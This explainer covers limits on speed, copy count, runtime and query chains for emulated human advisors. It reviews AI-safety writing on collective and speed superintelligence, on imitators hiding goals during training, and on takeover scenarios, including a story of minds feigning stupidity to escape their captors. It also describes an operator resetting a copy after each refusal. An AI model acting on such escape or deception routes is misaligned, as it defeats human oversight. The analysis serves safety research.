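# Limits on speed, copies and running time for emulated human advisors

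## What is an emulated human advisor, and which quantities can be limited?

An emulated human advisor is a computer program that answers questions as one particular person would, such as a scientist, judge or security specialist whose judgement others already trust. Interest in such programs comes partly from AI safety. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual proposal as copying trusted people and running the copies fast during the most dangerous period of AI development. The proposal is appealing because trusted experts are few and a program can be run many times, but the memo expresses doubt that it would work in practice.

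A single emulated advisor is no more capable than the person it copies, but a thousand of them working without pause at a hundred times human speed could together be far more capable than any human. This is a reason for limits even if the person is decent. Operators can limit how fast each copy runs, how long it runs, how many copies run at once, and how many successive questions the operators ask that each build on the last answer. Whether these limits would keep the advisor near human level, and how much useful work would be lost, depends on exactly what each one restricts.

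### A scientist reviews a plan

Suppose a health agency wants to build a laboratory for dangerous viruses. It trusts one microbiologist, Ruiz, to find the flaws in the plan, which would take her about a week. The agency has an emulation of her. It loads the snapshot, the saved starting state of the program, gives the emulation the plan, and stops the program once the emulation has written a review. The next task begins from the same snapshot, so the emulation has no memory of the laboratory plan.

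If the emulation is good, the agency gets roughly the review Ruiz would have written, including any oversights. Nothing about this is superhuman yet, but the agency has options it never had with Ruiz herself. It could start fifty copies and give each a different part of the building, or run one copy a hundred times faster and have the week's work in under two hours. It could also leave a copy running for a year of its own time, or repeatedly hand the finished review to a fresh copy to improve.

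### Copying the brain or learning the behaviour

There are two main ways to make a program like this. One is brain emulation, which runs a detailed model of a scanned brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists three requirements: scanning the brain in enough detail, translating the scans into a model, and having the hardware to run it. In present scanning methods, technicians fix the brain tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each one. This destroys the brain, so Ruiz would have to be already dead or willing to die.

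Developers train a learned imitator, without a scan, on a record of what a person wrote, said and chose, and it predicts what that person would do next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how one might use a very strong predictor of this sort. One example is to give the model an observation of a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation of the result one year later. To answer well, the model has to infer what the researcher would have been doing and thinking in between. It might take only minutes to produce an output that represents a year of someone's work, which suggests that subjective time may be hard to measure in a learned imitator.

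The word "emulation" can cover both routes, but neuroscientists often use it more strictly. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve it for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make one up. A true emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain.

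"Faithful" therefore means something different on each route. For a brain emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely the model's predictions match the biological original. One can compare predicted and recorded neural activity, or put the model in a simulated body and compare behaviour. The test is harder for an advisor, because the match must hold for judgement on unfamiliar problems and last as long as the job does.

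The assumption that an emulation is faithful gets weaker the longer a copy runs. The LessWrong memo sorts the brain's workings by timescale. Neurons respond to inputs within milliseconds, and scientists understand that part fairly well. Synapses, the connections between neurons, change in strength over minutes to hours, and the wiring itself changes over days to weeks. Much less is known about the rules for either, and most existing brain models leave these slower changes out. The memo expects such a frozen model to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, since it cannot form new memories. A frozen Ruiz might answer a quick question about air filters, but she could not read the drawings on Monday and remember them on Friday. If the model included the slow changes but had them slightly wrong, the memo guesses that the effect would resemble that of long-term drug use, leaving the person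 recognisable but with altered learning, emotions and personality.

A learned imitator is faithful if it gives the answers that the person would have given to questions outside the record. It may instead fill gaps with whatever is typical of people in general. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that has little information about Hubinger and is given evidence that he is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. It might infer that he is going home to his family. In fact he grew up in the Bay Area, and a model with more information about him would look for some other reason. They also point out that trusting a model's step-by-step reasoning means trusting that it is predicting a trustworthy reasoner at every step. During a long piece of work, an imitator has more chances to switch from imitating Ruiz to imitating a generic microbiologist or someone else.

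### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book supplies the standard vocabulary for what a group of fast copies might become. He calls an intellect superintelligent if it greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and he distinguishes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the definition to pages 53–54 of the book.
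- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or group across many general fields.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, however long they take. The comparison here is with the gap between humans and other animals.

Speed and numbers have different effects even on small tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, the same reading group's guide to the chapter on these forms, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at the same time find it only a little sooner than one would. Extra people help most when a task splits into parts that can be done simultaneously.

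A faithful copy of Ruiz creates a direct risk of speed and collective superintelligence, because neither requires improving the copy. Operators get speed superintelligence by running the program faster, and collective superintelligence by running more copies and organising them well. Bostrom also thought that copies might cooperate better than people do. In reading notes on his book, titled *Superintelligence*, Pollock quotes a passage on "copy clans", groups of nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the conflicting goals that slow down human organisations.

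A faithful copy has, by definition, the same quality of mind as the original, so a thousand copies of Ruiz still have only Ruiz's insight. In another passage that Pollock quotes, Bostrom suggests that a loosely connected collective might be unable to solve some problems, particularly those with many interlocking parts and no steps that anyone can check separately, unless it first amplified its own intelligence. Ruiz's copies could do this by using their time to design a better mind, or by editing themselves, which is much easier for a program than for a brain. Once edited, they would no longer be faithful copies of Ruiz, and they could exceed human ability even under a rule that limited them to human speed.

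Hubinger and colleagues don't count the aggregate this way. They call a system "narrowly superhuman" based on how it does on individual tasks, even if it can simulate many such minds over long stretches of subjective time. That is a reasonable way to describe how clever a model is, but it leaves out most of what an operator would want to know about a thousand copies of Ruiz, which are extraordinary only in aggregate.

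### The four quantities

All the limits depend on subjective time, which is time as the emulated person would experience it. Calendar time is the time that passes for everyone else.

| Quantity | Symbol | What it measures | In the case of Ruiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed factor | s | Subjective time divided by calendar time; s = 1 is human speed | At s = 100 her week of thinking takes about 1.7 hours |
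| Serial runtime | τ | Subjective time that one copy runs before operators stop it or reset it to the snapshot | One week for an ordinary review, or a year if nobody stops her |
| Number of copies | N | Copies that run at the same time | Fifty, with one for each part of the building |
| Chain length | k | Queries in succession, each using the answer to the one before | Ten, if nine fresh copies revise the first review in turn |

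People often confuse speed with serial runtime because a fast copy accumulates subjective time quickly, but speed is a rate and runtime is an amount. A copy with s = 100 and τ = one hour finishes in 36 seconds of calendar time, too fast for any human to read along, and a runtime limit would not slow it down. But it has lived through only one hour, which leaves little room for its aims or judgement to drift from those of the snapshot. A copy with s = 1 and τ = ten years runs slowly enough for its overseers to follow everything at their own pace. By the end, though, it has had ten years of experiences that the original Ruiz never had, and they could have changed its mind in ways that a speed limit does nothing to prevent.

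### Adding up the work

Two totals matter. One is subjective labour, the amount of thinking that all the copies do between them. If T is the calendar time for which the copies run, then:

subjective labour = N × s × T

The other is serial depth, the longest run of subjective thinking in which each part depends on the part before. For a copy that runs without a break:

serial depth = s × T

For a chain of k queries, in which every copy uses its full runtime:

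serial depth = k × τ

These are upper bounds. The labour formula assumes that no copy is ever idle. The depth formulas assume that all the thinking builds on itself, but a copy that spends a month on thirty unrelated one-day problems has a depth of only one day.

In the unlimited case, the agency runs 1,000 copies of Ruiz at 100 times human speed for one calendar week. The total labour is 1,000 × 100 × 1 = 100,000 subjective weeks, or about 1,900 years. At 45 working weeks a year, that equals about 55 forty-year careers. The serial depth is only 100 weeks, because each copy thinks for 100 subjective weeks.

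The same amount of labour can come with very different depths, depending on how operators mix speed and numbers:

| Copies (N) | Speed (s) | Labour in one calendar week | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 week | 1 week |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 weeks | 1 week |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 weeks | 100 weeks |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 weeks | 100,000 weeks |

In a week, a hundred thousand copies at human speed could check every pipe and valve in a very large number of laboratories, but none could get further along a single line of thought than Ruiz could. One copy at s = 100,000 could follow a single line of thought for 1,900 subjective years in that week, if a human mind could endure that long.

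Suppose the agency keeps the 1,000 copies and the speed of 100 but resets every copy after one subjective day. Each of the 1,000 places then completes 700 one-day runs in a calendar week, so the total is still 700,000 subjective days, or 100,000 weeks. The depth falls from 100 weeks to one day, provided that no copy sees another's answer. If the agency does pass answers along, it can build a chain of 700 queries, and k × τ = 700 days, which on paper restores the full depth of 100 weeks. Whether a chain of one-day Ruizes can do what one Ruiz does in 100 weeks depends on how much each can hand over to the next.

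A chain of k queries takes k × τ / s of calendar time, so in a period T its depth cannot exceed s × T. Chaining therefore gets around a limit on runtime but not a limit on speed. At s = 1, for example, a chain that runs for one week is at most one week deep, however many resets it contains.

### How near either kind of advisor is

Nobody has emulated a human brain or anything close to one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Complete synapse-level wiring maps exist only for small animals such as roundworms and fruit flies. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of one that researchers have reconstructed is about one cubic millimetre, in which they identified roughly 16,000 cells and fully checked 104 neurons.

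Even for the fly, having a map of the brain is far from having an emulation. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fruit fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. After a wave of online demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that every neuron in the 2024 model had identical parameters, and that the researchers scaled the strength of all connections by a single number found by trial and error. The wiring map does not give the true strength or delay of each synapse.

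The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts emulating a human brain a few decades away. Stanford researchers have since announced plans for a digital twin of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that they will spend five years collecting the data to train it, and that its feasibility is still in question.

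Hardware would also impose limits. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate on their website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, that a human-scale simulation would need one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Using the same group's figures, the LessWrong memo estimates that each emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, at a cost of some $40,000 an hour. It also puts the top speed at around five times human speed. The chips have to exchange updates after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and at ten times human speed the calculations alone would take longer than the time available. For comparison, a 2024 simulation with 86 billion much simpler neurons ran at about 1/120 of real time.

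The memo's author made these rough estimates with a good deal of help from an AI model, and cheaper methods could overturn them. If they are right, the unlimited example shrinks a lot. A thousand copies of Ruiz at s = 5 would do about 96 years of work in a calendar week and cost roughly $6.7 billion.

Learned imitators, by contrast, already exist as "digital twins", which researchers build by giving a language model one person's survey answers or writings, but they do not yet imitate that person very well. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given rich data on an individual scored 0.748 for accuracy, twins given only demographic details scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The difference between the two kinds of twin was not statistically significant. The rich data did improve the correlation between twins and people, but it stayed modest. *Large Language Models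 as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires, where a model can have a low average error by staying close to what most people answer. The best case in that paper was GPT-4, a model from 2023, so newer systems may do better.

None of these studies had a twin review a technical plan, and the builders of survey twins often have a less demanding goal. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) says that every twin loses part of the person and needs only to be close enough to be useful, for instance by giving realistic totals across a group. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, but the health agency is relying on a twin of one person, Ruiz, whom it chose because it trusts her in particular. A twin that answered like an average microbiologist would be of no use to it.

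This route does, however, make it easy to run many copies. The LessWrong memo estimates that the chips needed for one brain emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model at the same time.

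## Why would copies of a decent person need limits?

If Ruiz is careful and means well, a program that thinks as she does should be careful and mean well too, and it isn't obvious why a thousand copies of her would be worse than one. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the most direct case for this kind of trust in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an *AI Magazine* article about learned imitators. They argue that an advanced imitator would very likely not gain total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenceless, and then cause or allow human extinction.

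The basic argument starts from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from a real person. Developers train imitators to make that as hard as possible, so better training should make this outcome less likely.

Most of the paper deals with six stories in which an imitator turns dangerous anyway, usually because some part of the program develops goals of its own. In one of them, that part plays along during training and acts on its goals after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that the only useful thing such a part could do during training is approve the human imitation every time. A fixed "yes" would do the same job, so they expect further training to gradually remove the part. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends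 on how developers build the network.

They conclude that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from AI systems that plan over the long term to achieve a goal, and they warn against heavily restricting the safer kind. The health agency could read this as permission to run as many copies of Ruiz as it likes.

### Does the argument cover a million fast copies?

All six rebuttals in the paper's preprint are about what might happen inside a single imitator. The preprint does not discuss how fast an imitator runs or how many copies exist.

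The paper's standard for a good imitation also applies to one imitator at a time. A program meets it if, given what a person has seen so far, it does what that person would do next. A million copies of Ruiz could all meet this standard. At s = 100, they would get through 100 million subjective years of thinking in one calendar year, more than any human has ever had. Together they could do something no human has ever done, even if every email and calculation was just what Ruiz would have produced, so an unprecedented result would not show that any copy was a bad imitation.

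No empire or company has ever gained total control, but this doesn't show that the million copies would fail too, because those groups always had rivals who thought as fast as they did. The copies' rivals would get one day to respond for every hundred days the copies spent planning.

One of the six rebuttals explicitly relies on a limit of human ability. It addresses a scenario in which an imitator comes to treat its own output as a story about an AI taking over the world, and continues it. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can describe a fictional takeover but can't write a plan that would work in reality. This is convincing for a single author, but much less so for one with a million copies of herself and a subjective century to think in every calendar year.

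In a discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter addressed as Matthew accepted their conclusion but not their reasoning. He thinks no human has taken total control because none has been able to, which is no evidence of what people would do if they could. A defender of the paper replied that most people lose interest in further wealth once they have plenty, and that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would do the same. Matthew answered that people gain power gradually because they aren't able to gain it faster. He said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. That is a guess, and nobody has data on how people behave with that much power.

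Matthew thinks imitators are safe because he doubts they would become extremely powerful. This is a good reason for one Ruiz at human speed, but it gets weaker every time an operator raises N or s.

Cohen had already asked in *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, whether imitations of humans could form a "singleton", a single power strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. His reasons for optimism were that the imitations could run much faster than people and that there could be very many of them. According to a reply defending the idea, operators could stay in charge by offering incentives, and copies with manageable tasks and a pleasant life would have to be very unlike humans to organise a rebellion.

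That may be right, but in this plan the operators gain more control than any human has ever had, with the help of copies that imitate humans perfectly. We can learn little from history about whether someone could do this.

Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction holds up better. Making more copies of Ruiz would not make her favour the death of everyone she knows. But the claim covers only extinction that the imitator causes or allows after taking control, not a lasting tyranny or a disaster that a million well-meaning copies cause by mistake.

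### How human-level minds add up to more

Cohen is also a co-author of a paper that deals directly with ability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, consider the hope that an AI trained to imitate people would at least stay at a human level. They think it could go well beyond that level, for several reasons:

- **Breadth.** Developers train language models on nearly everything people have written, so one model can draw on more knowledge than any single person has.
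- **Tools and search.** An AI can write new software and run it on many machines. It can also search through possibilities on a scale no human can match, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did.
- **Speed.** It can carry out a complicated plan much faster than a person could.
- **Communication.** Millions of instances could exchange information at high rates, while humans have to rely on speech and writing.
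- **Self-replication.** An AI that wants its goals to survive has a reason to make more copies of itself, provided that the copies share those goals. Bengio and colleagues think this alone might take an imitator past human ability.

A faithful emulation of Ruiz knows only what Ruiz knows, so breadth doesn't apply. Communication applies in part. Her copies would read and write as she does, but they would start with the same training and habits, so they would have less to explain to one another. The other three apply fully if the agency gives her a computer and lets her run fast, or if she can start new copies herself.

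The only concrete demonstration behind these arguments is AlphaGo, which plays one board game. Still, the arguments rest on few assumptions. They apply even if the imitation is good and has no hidden goal, so someone can accept everything Cohen and Hutter wrote about motives and still expect superhuman results. Bengio and colleagues warn that superhuman abilities could be a serious danger in an agent with "even ordinary human self-preservation instincts or human moral flaws".

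### A billion kind people

Someone might accept all this about ability and still think that the copies would use it well. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay with a long comment thread, makes an argument of this kind. Its author, whom one commenter calls David, works at the European AI Office and writes in a personal capacity. His target is the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. David offers a counter-example in eight steps:

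1. Take some friends who are clever and work well in large teams. Billions of emulations of them, at 100 times human speed, would probably soon outdo humanity in science, economics and war.
2. Some of these friends are decent enough that the collective would probably not kill everyone.
3. Developers could probably use methods like today's to make AIs about as clever, cooperative and decent as the friends, at least over a few years of normal conditions.
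4. Billions of these AIs, at the same speed, would also outdo humanity.
5. This collective meets the book's definition of a superintelligence.
6. It would probably not kill everyone either.
7. Running an AI faster and in more copies still counts as using methods like today's.
8. Someone could therefore build a superintelligence with such methods without everyone dying.

David thinks step 3 is the most open to dispute. For an emulated advisor, the first two steps matter most, because a faithful copy already has the original's character.

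Step 1 is easy to believe if the hardware exists. One billion copies at s = 100 would live through 100 billion subjective years in each calendar year, about twelve times as many as everyone now alive. Brain emulations are far too expensive for this, since a billion would cost $40 trillion an hour at the LessWrong memo's estimate. Learned imitators would be much cheaper.

In support of step 2, David says that most people would not start killing others just because copies of them formed a collective. For readers who worry that the copies would gradually change, he adds precautions, including a maximum running time for every copy and having newer copies supervise older ones. So despite his optimism about the copies, he restricts their running time (τ), though he leaves their number (N) and speed (s) almost completely free.

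Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a period when AIs can't yet take over and a later one when they can, and they think the transition is especially dangerous because nobody gets to practise it. David also notes that one human-level AI running at human speed clearly couldn't take over. In his story, people make the transition by going from one instance to billions and from normal speed to 100 times that. The health agency could likewise study one Ruiz for years, find nothing wrong, and then make the same transition by raising N and s. Its study of one copy would not have shown how a billion of them behave together.

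### Replies and a concession

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the comments that a civilisation of human-level minds differs in many ways from one such mind, so many new things can go wrong. In particular, it might build a different AI that was far more powerful and badly misaligned, as he thinks real humans are likely to do now. Another commenter feared that billions of very fast people might try to build such an AI immediately, bringing disaster in months instead of years.

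Copies of a decent person could do harm without malice, and choosing a better person to copy would not easily solve this. Many decent people work on AI today, and some of them think the technology could be catastrophic. At s = 100 (100 times human speed), copies of such people would get through ten years of research in about five weeks, leaving very little calendar time for anyone else to object.

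Others doubted that the collective would keep the character of its members. A commenter called plex thought that a huge population of minds copied from one friendly template would face a situation far outside anything the original had experienced, and that ideas might spread through it in extreme ways. J Bostock expected a collective of AIs to go "horrendously". His evidence was that language models left to talk to each other for a long time drift into obsessive talk of spirals, candles and the void. David replied that those conversations have no structure, and that adding fresh instances with instructions to watch for drift would probably keep a discussion fairly normal.

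Bostock's example is real behaviour, but it comes from language models with no job to do, unlike copies of a microbiologist checking a building plan. It bears more on learned imitators than on brain emulations. One reply in the same exchange draws this distinction. Its writer would expect brain emulations, but not a collective of language models, to keep to a moral system he could roughly endorse, because emulations are the same kind of thing as he is. He also points out that nobody has a real solution for a model that behaves well at normal speed but plans to take over once it runs at 1,000 times that speed in a huge group.

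In his answer to Byrnes, David concedes that he does not know whether a stable collective of human-level AIs that spares humanity is possible even in principle. He calls relying on one a "deeply irresponsible plan", with a worryingly high chance of causing extinction or other very bad outcomes. He maintains only that failure is less than 90% likely, which is enough to dispute the book's claim. He is more confident about emulations, and says that an army of copies of himself would not kill all humans, especially with his precautions in place.

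Odds slightly better than one in ten would be useless to the health agency. The agency also wouldn't be satisfied with a collective that merely spared humanity, since David accepts that the result of copying one person might be "suboptimal and undemocratic" for everyone else.

### Is the collective a superintelligence?

Hubinger and colleagues would not count a group of copies as superhuman because of its combined output, since their label "narrowly superhuman" depends on individual tasks. David does count such a group as superhuman, as Bostrom's term "collective superintelligence" would also suggest. He uses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's definition of superintelligence, an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

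David thinks the objection that a collective is not a single mind is only about wording, since AI systems often run several instances in parallel on one problem. He grants that extra copies might not help with every task, and that a collective might, for example, be worse than some philosophers at examining its own goals. But he thinks it would be silly to withhold the word from something that builds interstellar spacecraft and outwits the best generals.

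The two sides disagree partly because they worry about different things. Hubinger and colleagues want to know how much one can safely ask of a learned imitator. If someone asks it for work that no human could plausibly have done, the model may treat an AI as the likely author and start predicting that AI instead of a person. That AI could have any aims. The risk depends on how advanced each requested piece of work is, so it makes sense to judge task by task. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful requests could safely get the model to do anything that a conceivable human or group of humans could do.

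MIRI's definition is about what the whole system can do to everyone else, so it hardly matters whether that ability comes from one brilliant mind or a billion ordinary ones.

Suppose a law bans superintelligence and inspectors test for it by giving one copy of Ruiz a series of hard problems. The copy will score as Ruiz would, and the agency can then legally run a billion of them. A law based on the copies' combined ability would cover this case, but it would need a threshold, because any large university already outperforms any single human. Regulators could avoid arguing over the word "superintelligence" by writing the law in terms of N, s, τ and k.

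### Four dangers

The objections to running Ruiz without limits involve four different dangers, and a limit that helps with one may do nothing for another.

| Danger | Main driver | Effect of a short runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Sheer power | N × s, plus serial depth for problems that need long thought | Small if new copies replace the old ones |
| Change over long runs | τ, plus k if later copies inherit habits or aims from earlier ones | Large |
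| Human failings under unusual power | N × s, and the authority that operators grant | Small, because a fresh copy has them too |
| Misuse by the operator | N × s in the operator's hands | Possibly harmful |

**The copies' combined power** would be a problem even if each one stayed as sensible as Ruiz is today. Suppose a thousand fast copies produce 100,000 weeks of reasoning in a calendar week, all of it based on one mistaken assumption about how a virus spreads. If there were only one Ruiz, a colleague might notice the mistake before anyone acted on it, but with a thousand copies the agency may have redesigned every laboratory in the country by then. Lowering N or s would help because it reduces the total amount of reasoning, which daily resets leave unchanged.

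**Change over long runs** depends mainly on τ, as with the copy that lives through ten years at human speed. A large N can also contribute if plex is right about how ideas would spread among the copies, since a new copy would pick up the others' beliefs. Starting each link in the chain from the snapshot helps less if that link receives pages of advice from a predecessor that has changed.

**Human failings under unusual power** can appear even if the copy hasn't changed. The computer engineer Wei Dai uses the term "human safety problems" for the ways people, and therefore imitations of people, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. One commenter on *The IABIED statement is not literally true* argued that even a well-meaning person finds it hard to think clearly about trade-offs when she alone decides who lives and who dies. Another pointed out that identical minds share the same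 blind spots. Unlike a thousand different human reviewers, a thousand copies of Ruiz would tend to miss the same thing, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

A copy could go wrong this way in its first minute, so no runtime limit is short enough to prevent it. Fewer copies and lower speeds help by making the copies' position less unusual. Letting the copies advise but not decide also helps, but none of the four quantities measures that limit on their authority.

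**Misuse** is the only one of the four in which the copies may be blameless. Ruiz might refuse to help someone make a virus more dangerous. But an operator who controls the snapshot can reset her after each refusal and try a new story, and she won't remember the earlier attempts. He can also divide the project into harmless-looking questions and give each to a different copy. A short runtime makes both tricks easier, because no copy sees enough to become suspicious. The copies also can't resign or warn the newspapers, as a would-be tyrant's human employees sometimes do.

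Copying a decent person gives some protection against a bad operator, because she will refuse to help him when she understands what is going on. When she doesn't, tighter limits on the number of copies and their speed reduce how much work he can get out of her. But the operator usually sets those limits, so they restrain him only if someone else can stop him from raising them.

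## Does holding the advisor to human thinking speed keep it at human level?

Under a speed cap of s = 1, a single copy of Ruiz stays at human level in a fairly strict sense. After a week it has had a week to think, so if it is faithful, it can do about what Ruiz would have done in that week. Resets and chains don't change this, because serial depth can't exceed s × T.

Holding the copy to human speed helps its overseers most. While an overseer takes an hour for lunch, a copy running at s = 100 has 100 hours to think, or two and a half working weeks, while a copy at s = 1 has one hour. At s = 1, she can read the copy's notes as it writes them, ask a colleague about a strange passage, and stop the program before it gets much further. If the copy tried something its overseers wanted to prevent, it couldn't react faster than they could.

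Institutions react more slowly than individuals. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks when an AI would act too fast for each to respond, and puts the reaction time of individuals at seconds or minutes and of governments at weeks or months. Capping the advisor at human speed therefore protects an individual overseer more than a committee that meets every three months, because a copy running at human speed can get a lot done between meetings.

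### What the cap leaves open

The agency can still run as many copies as it likes. For work that can be split into parts, more copies can make up for much of the lost speed. An overseer who could comfortably follow one copy at s = 1 could not follow a thousand.

A copy can also run for years, since the speed cap doesn't limit how long the program runs. Even in a single week, the agency can get more work from copies than Ruiz could do herself. She works about 40 of the 168 hours, while the agency can continue through the night by replacing a tired copy with a rested one from the snapshot.

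The cap doesn't slow down the tools a copy uses. The real Ruiz has a computer too, so this doesn't by itself take the copy beyond human level. But if the copy can start other programs, the cap has to cover those too, or the copy could launch a faster version of itself.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose a much longer list of human limits for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the broad abilities of a person. They would restrict its operations per second, storage and working memory to prevent speed superintelligence. They accept that this isn't enough, because evolution may not have given the brain efficient methods, and a better-designed program could then do more with the same number of operations. The AI could also buy extra computing power online. They would therefore forbid it to rewrite itself and would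 add human biases. One is the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about one's own plans, which they hope would make an attempted takeover fail.

A faithful copy of Ruiz already has her memory and biases. It also avoids Trazzi and Yampolskiy's worry that an AI as heavily constrained as their own design might not be generally intelligent. Their hardware limits don't carry over, though, because they consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, and a brain emulation would need at least a petabyte, or 100,000 times as much, just to run. A limit on subjective time fits an emulation better. The planning fallacy is weak protection anyway, since many people prone to it have carried out successful coups.

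### The case that speed alone is powerful

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about what a fast civilisation could do to a slow one. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, astronomers see stars change brightness, one per second, in a pattern that turns out to be a crude picture. A new picture arrives every ten years. By the third, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the universe the pictures come from. People eventually realise that they are in a simulation and that the aliens running it are not very intelligent.

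Humanity then pretends to be stupid, studies the aliens' psychology, and persuades them to give it access to their internet. It tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that arrive in the post, and the mixture builds tiny machines in the aliens' world. The escape takes three alien days, or half a billion human years.

Those figures imply a speed factor of about 60 billion. At s = 100, the same half-billion years of work would take five million calendar years, so we can learn little from the story about the speeds anyone might give Ruiz. The humans also have advantages other than speed, including a whole civilisation of clever people and captors who would be unintelligent at any speed. Still, the escape depends on speed, because at s = 1 the aliens would have had half a billion years to become suspicious.

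Yudkowsky later wrote that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences", because he expects better ways of thinking to matter more than faster thinking. They would be speed superintelligences by Bostrom's definition, so the disagreement is partly about the word. But Yudkowsky also explains why speed is hard to replace with more researchers. Many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and Intel doesn't expect to produce new chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers. He thinks an extra decade does more for science than extra scientists do. If so, running more copies can't fully make up for a speed cap.

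Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes how speed could feed on itself. Suppose that chip designers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is:

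2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In theory, speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would prevent this, but he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limit. He calls the process a "speed explosion" and traces the argument to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher.

With a cap of s = 1, the designers never speed up, however good their chips become. Every doubling of computer speed takes two years, so computers are four times as fast after four years. The cap would therefore stop this particular loop. It is less clear whether the loop would ever start. Yudkowsky, who had made the argument in 1996, noted in 2013 that the speed of a single processor had barely improved since 2004, and he no longer expected hardware speed to be a major factor.

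The emulated designers could also work on something other than chips, such as a mind cleverer than a human. Chalmers thinks that emulated brains "running on faster hardware or in large clusters" might build such a mind much sooner than people would, though he doesn't think that emulating brains more accurately would ever produce one. A speed cap rules out the faster hardware but still allows large clusters.

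### A year in a day

The writer Gwern considers a more modest speed in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. In the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, two people can enter the chamber and spend a year inside while one day passes outside, which makes s = 365. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for the extra time.

One reason is that the people inside still age. Someone who takes a degree in the chamber comes out a year older after living in something like a prison cell, and could have taken the same degree outside in more comfort. Isolation is an even bigger problem for research. If a scientist's hard drive fails or she needs one fact from a colleague, she may have to wait the rest of the year for a new drive or an answer. She can also waste months on a mistaken approach because nobody is there to correct her. A group would help a little, but groups can talk themselves into bad ideas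 too.

The chamber is most useful when people are racing each other and can bring everything they need. A hedge fund might send in its analysts for a year of research and have the results the next day. Gwern thinks firms would pay millions for this, but that the world would otherwise look much the same.

Most of these handicaps don't apply to an emulation. It doesn't age, so it could earn a dozen degrees. It runs on ordinary computers and can draw on the outside world's power grid and chip factories, so it is much easier to house than a person in a sealed room. It can also use the internet. At s = 365, a page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes, but that is far better than waiting a year, and the emulation can work on something else or slow to normal speed in the meantime. Its owners can also improve it in ways that aren't possible with a person, although an edited Ruiz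 would no longer be a faithful emulation. Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of fast thinking are imagining a mind stuck in the chamber.

The health agency might put Ruiz in something close to the chamber anyway, because an advisor with no internet access is safer. But at s = 100, the copy would experience a one-day wait for an engineer's reply as more than three months. The agency could pause the program until the reply came. The copy would then not experience the wait, but the review would still take the extra day.

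### How much of the job is thinking?

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of such waits on the whole job. Let p be the share of a task that consists of thinking, measured at human speed. Running the thinker faster shrinks that share to p/s and leaves the rest, 1 − p, unchanged:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

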